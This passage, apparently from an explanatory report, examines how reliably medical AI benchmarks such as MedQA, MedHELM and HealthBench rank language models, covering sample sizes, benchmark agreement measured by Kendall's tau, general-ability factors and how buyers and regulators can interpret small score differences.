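Miller also calculates how many questions a benchmark needs. In one example with paired scores, detecting a true three-point difference four times out of five takes about 969 questions. The example uses a variance of 1/9 where its assumptions imply 1/12, and correcting this error lowers the number to about 727. Either way, detecting a two-point difference takes more than twice as many questions as detecting a three-point one.

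Few benchmark papers report any of this information. In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 papers, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### When models take different tests

Models can't be compared on the same cases when each team tests its model on its own private data. Suppose one company reports 84% on notes from a hospital in Leeds and another reports 81% on notes from one in Lyon. The second model may still be the better one, because its test may have had harder cases, longer notes or stricter graders.

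Public benchmarks don't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* points out that studies use different prompts, report different subsets of the benchmarks, and extract answers from replies in different ways. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) lists four medical leaderboards. Three include MedQA and MedMCQA, but the fourth, MedHELM, includes neither. Leaderboards also test different models. Only six of the 71 models that Luo and colleagues tested had results on MedHELM.

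Private data can support comparisons if one team runs every model on it. Wu and colleagues do this with NOHARM and publish a leaderboard. Model rankings on its public and private cases correlated at 0.92, so outsiders can use the public cases as a rough check on the hidden ones. If a hospital tests one model on its records and never uses the data again, other researchers cannot use the result to compare models.

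### Whether medical benchmarks rank models alike

If different medical benchmarks ranked models in the same order, it would matter less which one a buyer consulted. Luo and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking from their exam questions with rankings from other tests. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. The last column below converts tau into the approximate share of pairs in the same order.

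| Test compared with the exam ranking | Models on both | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedHELM, many clinical tasks | 6 | 0.73 | 87% |
| Users' votes on medical answers | 36 | 0.57 | 78% |
| HealthBench | 8 | 0.55 | 77% |
| Safety of answers | 14 | 0.51 | 75% |
| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 0.46 | 73% |
| Experts' votes on medical answers | 21 | 0.44 | 72% |
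| Writing clinical notes | 14 | 0.34 | 67% |
| Summarising notes | 14 | −0.30 | 35% |

On most of these tests, the exam ranking correctly predicts which of two models will do better about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. This is useful for ruling out weak models. The ranking is probably less accurate for buyers such as hospitals, which usually choose among a few of the best models. The 71 models ranged from small ones that can run on a laptop to some of the largest available, and pairs that far apart are easy to order.

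With only 14 models, the negative result for summaries isn't statistically significant and could be due to chance. That makes it weak evidence for the conclusion Luo and colleagues draw from it, that their exam questions measure medical reasoning and not general skill with language. A hospital that wants a model to write summaries should test it on summaries.

Better scoring of the exam questions made little difference. Ranking models by estimated ability instead of plain accuracy improved agreement on four of the six tests that had a reasonably clear relationship with the exams, and left it unchanged on the other two. But the median improvement in tau was only 0.026, and none was individually significant.

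Part of the disagreement may come from what people ask. *MedArena* (2026) lets clinicians enter their own questions and choose between two models' answers. Only a third of the questions resembled the factual recall questions on exams. Most were about choosing treatments, writing documentation or communicating with patients.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Two benchmarks may also agree because they share a format. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, reasoning, bias and refusal of harmful requests. MedQA was the only medical benchmark, and the summarisation tests used news articles. They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable.

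Psychologists expect two patterns from good tests. Tests of the same thing should rank people similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different things should agree less (discriminant validity). The ability benchmarks mostly showed the first pattern, but only summarisation showed the second. Rankings on knowledge tests matched rankings on reasoning tests about as well as they matched rankings on other knowledge tests.

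Desai and colleagues found the same result in answers to individual questions. They predicted whether a model would get a question right, using either one ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. When the pair was a knowledge test and a reasoning test, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high rank on MedQA is therefore weak evidence of medical knowledge in particular, since a general reasoning test might have ranked the models in much the same order.

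In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, two tests ranked models more similarly if they shared a scoring method or a subject, but the effect of the scoring method was about twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). Tests graded by a language model produced especially similar rankings, but all of them were about refusing harmful requests, so the similarity could come from the subject. A multiple-choice refusal test gives clearer evidence, because its ranking was closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of other refusal tests. Medical researchers could check for the same effect by giving models the same cases as multiple-choice questions and as free-text tasks.

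### The argument from a general ability

The benchmarks may also agree because some models are better at nearly everything. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general ability, g, to explain this. Language models show a similar pattern. Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

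If medical scores follow the same pattern, almost any difficult benchmark will usually rank the better model first. Reversals like the one between models A and B would be rare, because a model that was much worse on chronic illness would tend to be worse on other questions too. This is the best reason to think that an unrepresentative benchmark can still produce a useful ranking.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger factor, which accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five general benchmarks. Some of that comes from comparing old models with new ones, because newer models tend to score higher across benchmarks. When Krakauer compared each model with the score expected for its release date, the share fell to 77%.

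The factor also seems weaker among recent models. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% after developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. The last figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. But buyers mostly choose among models released within months of each other, so the figures for a single period are more relevant to them than the 90%.

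A common factor can arise because tests draw on overlapping sets of small skills rather than a single ability, an old objection to Spearman that Krakauer describes. For language models, the overlap could be in their training data.

Two benchmarks can correlate strongly and still rank many pairs of models in opposite orders. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.56 in one earlier study and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 put two randomly chosen models in the same order about 76% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, they do so about 69% of the time. Both percentages would be lower for models with similar scores.

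If medical benchmarks ranked models similarly, that would justify using a cheap one to draw up a shortlist. It would not show that any of them measures medical skill, since they could all be measuring general ability or rewarding the same exam technique. Nor would it show how often the best model is wrong. Only a comparison with real cases can test whether the rankings hold for patients. In a small experiment by Alaa and colleagues, models' rankings on MedQA had no clear relationship to their rankings on patients' notes.

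Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor from their results, though they suggest doing so in future work. A strong general factor would produce the agreement they found between knowledge and reasoning tests. Removing it would let researchers see whether medical benchmarks still had anything in common.

### What a two-point lead shows

Suppose a company announces that its model got 90% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions and a rival's got 88%, a lead of about 25 questions. From the totals alone, the margin of error on the difference is 2.4 points, so a buyer can't rule out luck. If the company publishes both models' individual answers and they disagreed on fewer than about 160 questions, a paired test would make luck an unlikely explanation.

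The buyer should also ask how many models the company compared and whether it prompted them all the same way. If 20 equally good models took this test and their mistakes were unrelated, the best and worst would typically score about three points apart.

If the lead remains after these checks, the buyer can conclude that the first model is slightly better at MedQA questions. That is a reason to keep both models on the shortlist and try them on the same local cases. A small trial will detect only large differences. With 300 cases and disagreement on a tenth of them, the margin of error on the difference between the models' scores is about 3.6 points. If the models still look equal, the buyer can reasonably choose on price or privacy.

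A regulator usually has to decide whether a product is safe enough for a stated use, and knowing that it scored higher than another model is little help with that. The 90% model still gets 127 questions wrong, and the total doesn't show how many of those mistakes would be dangerous.
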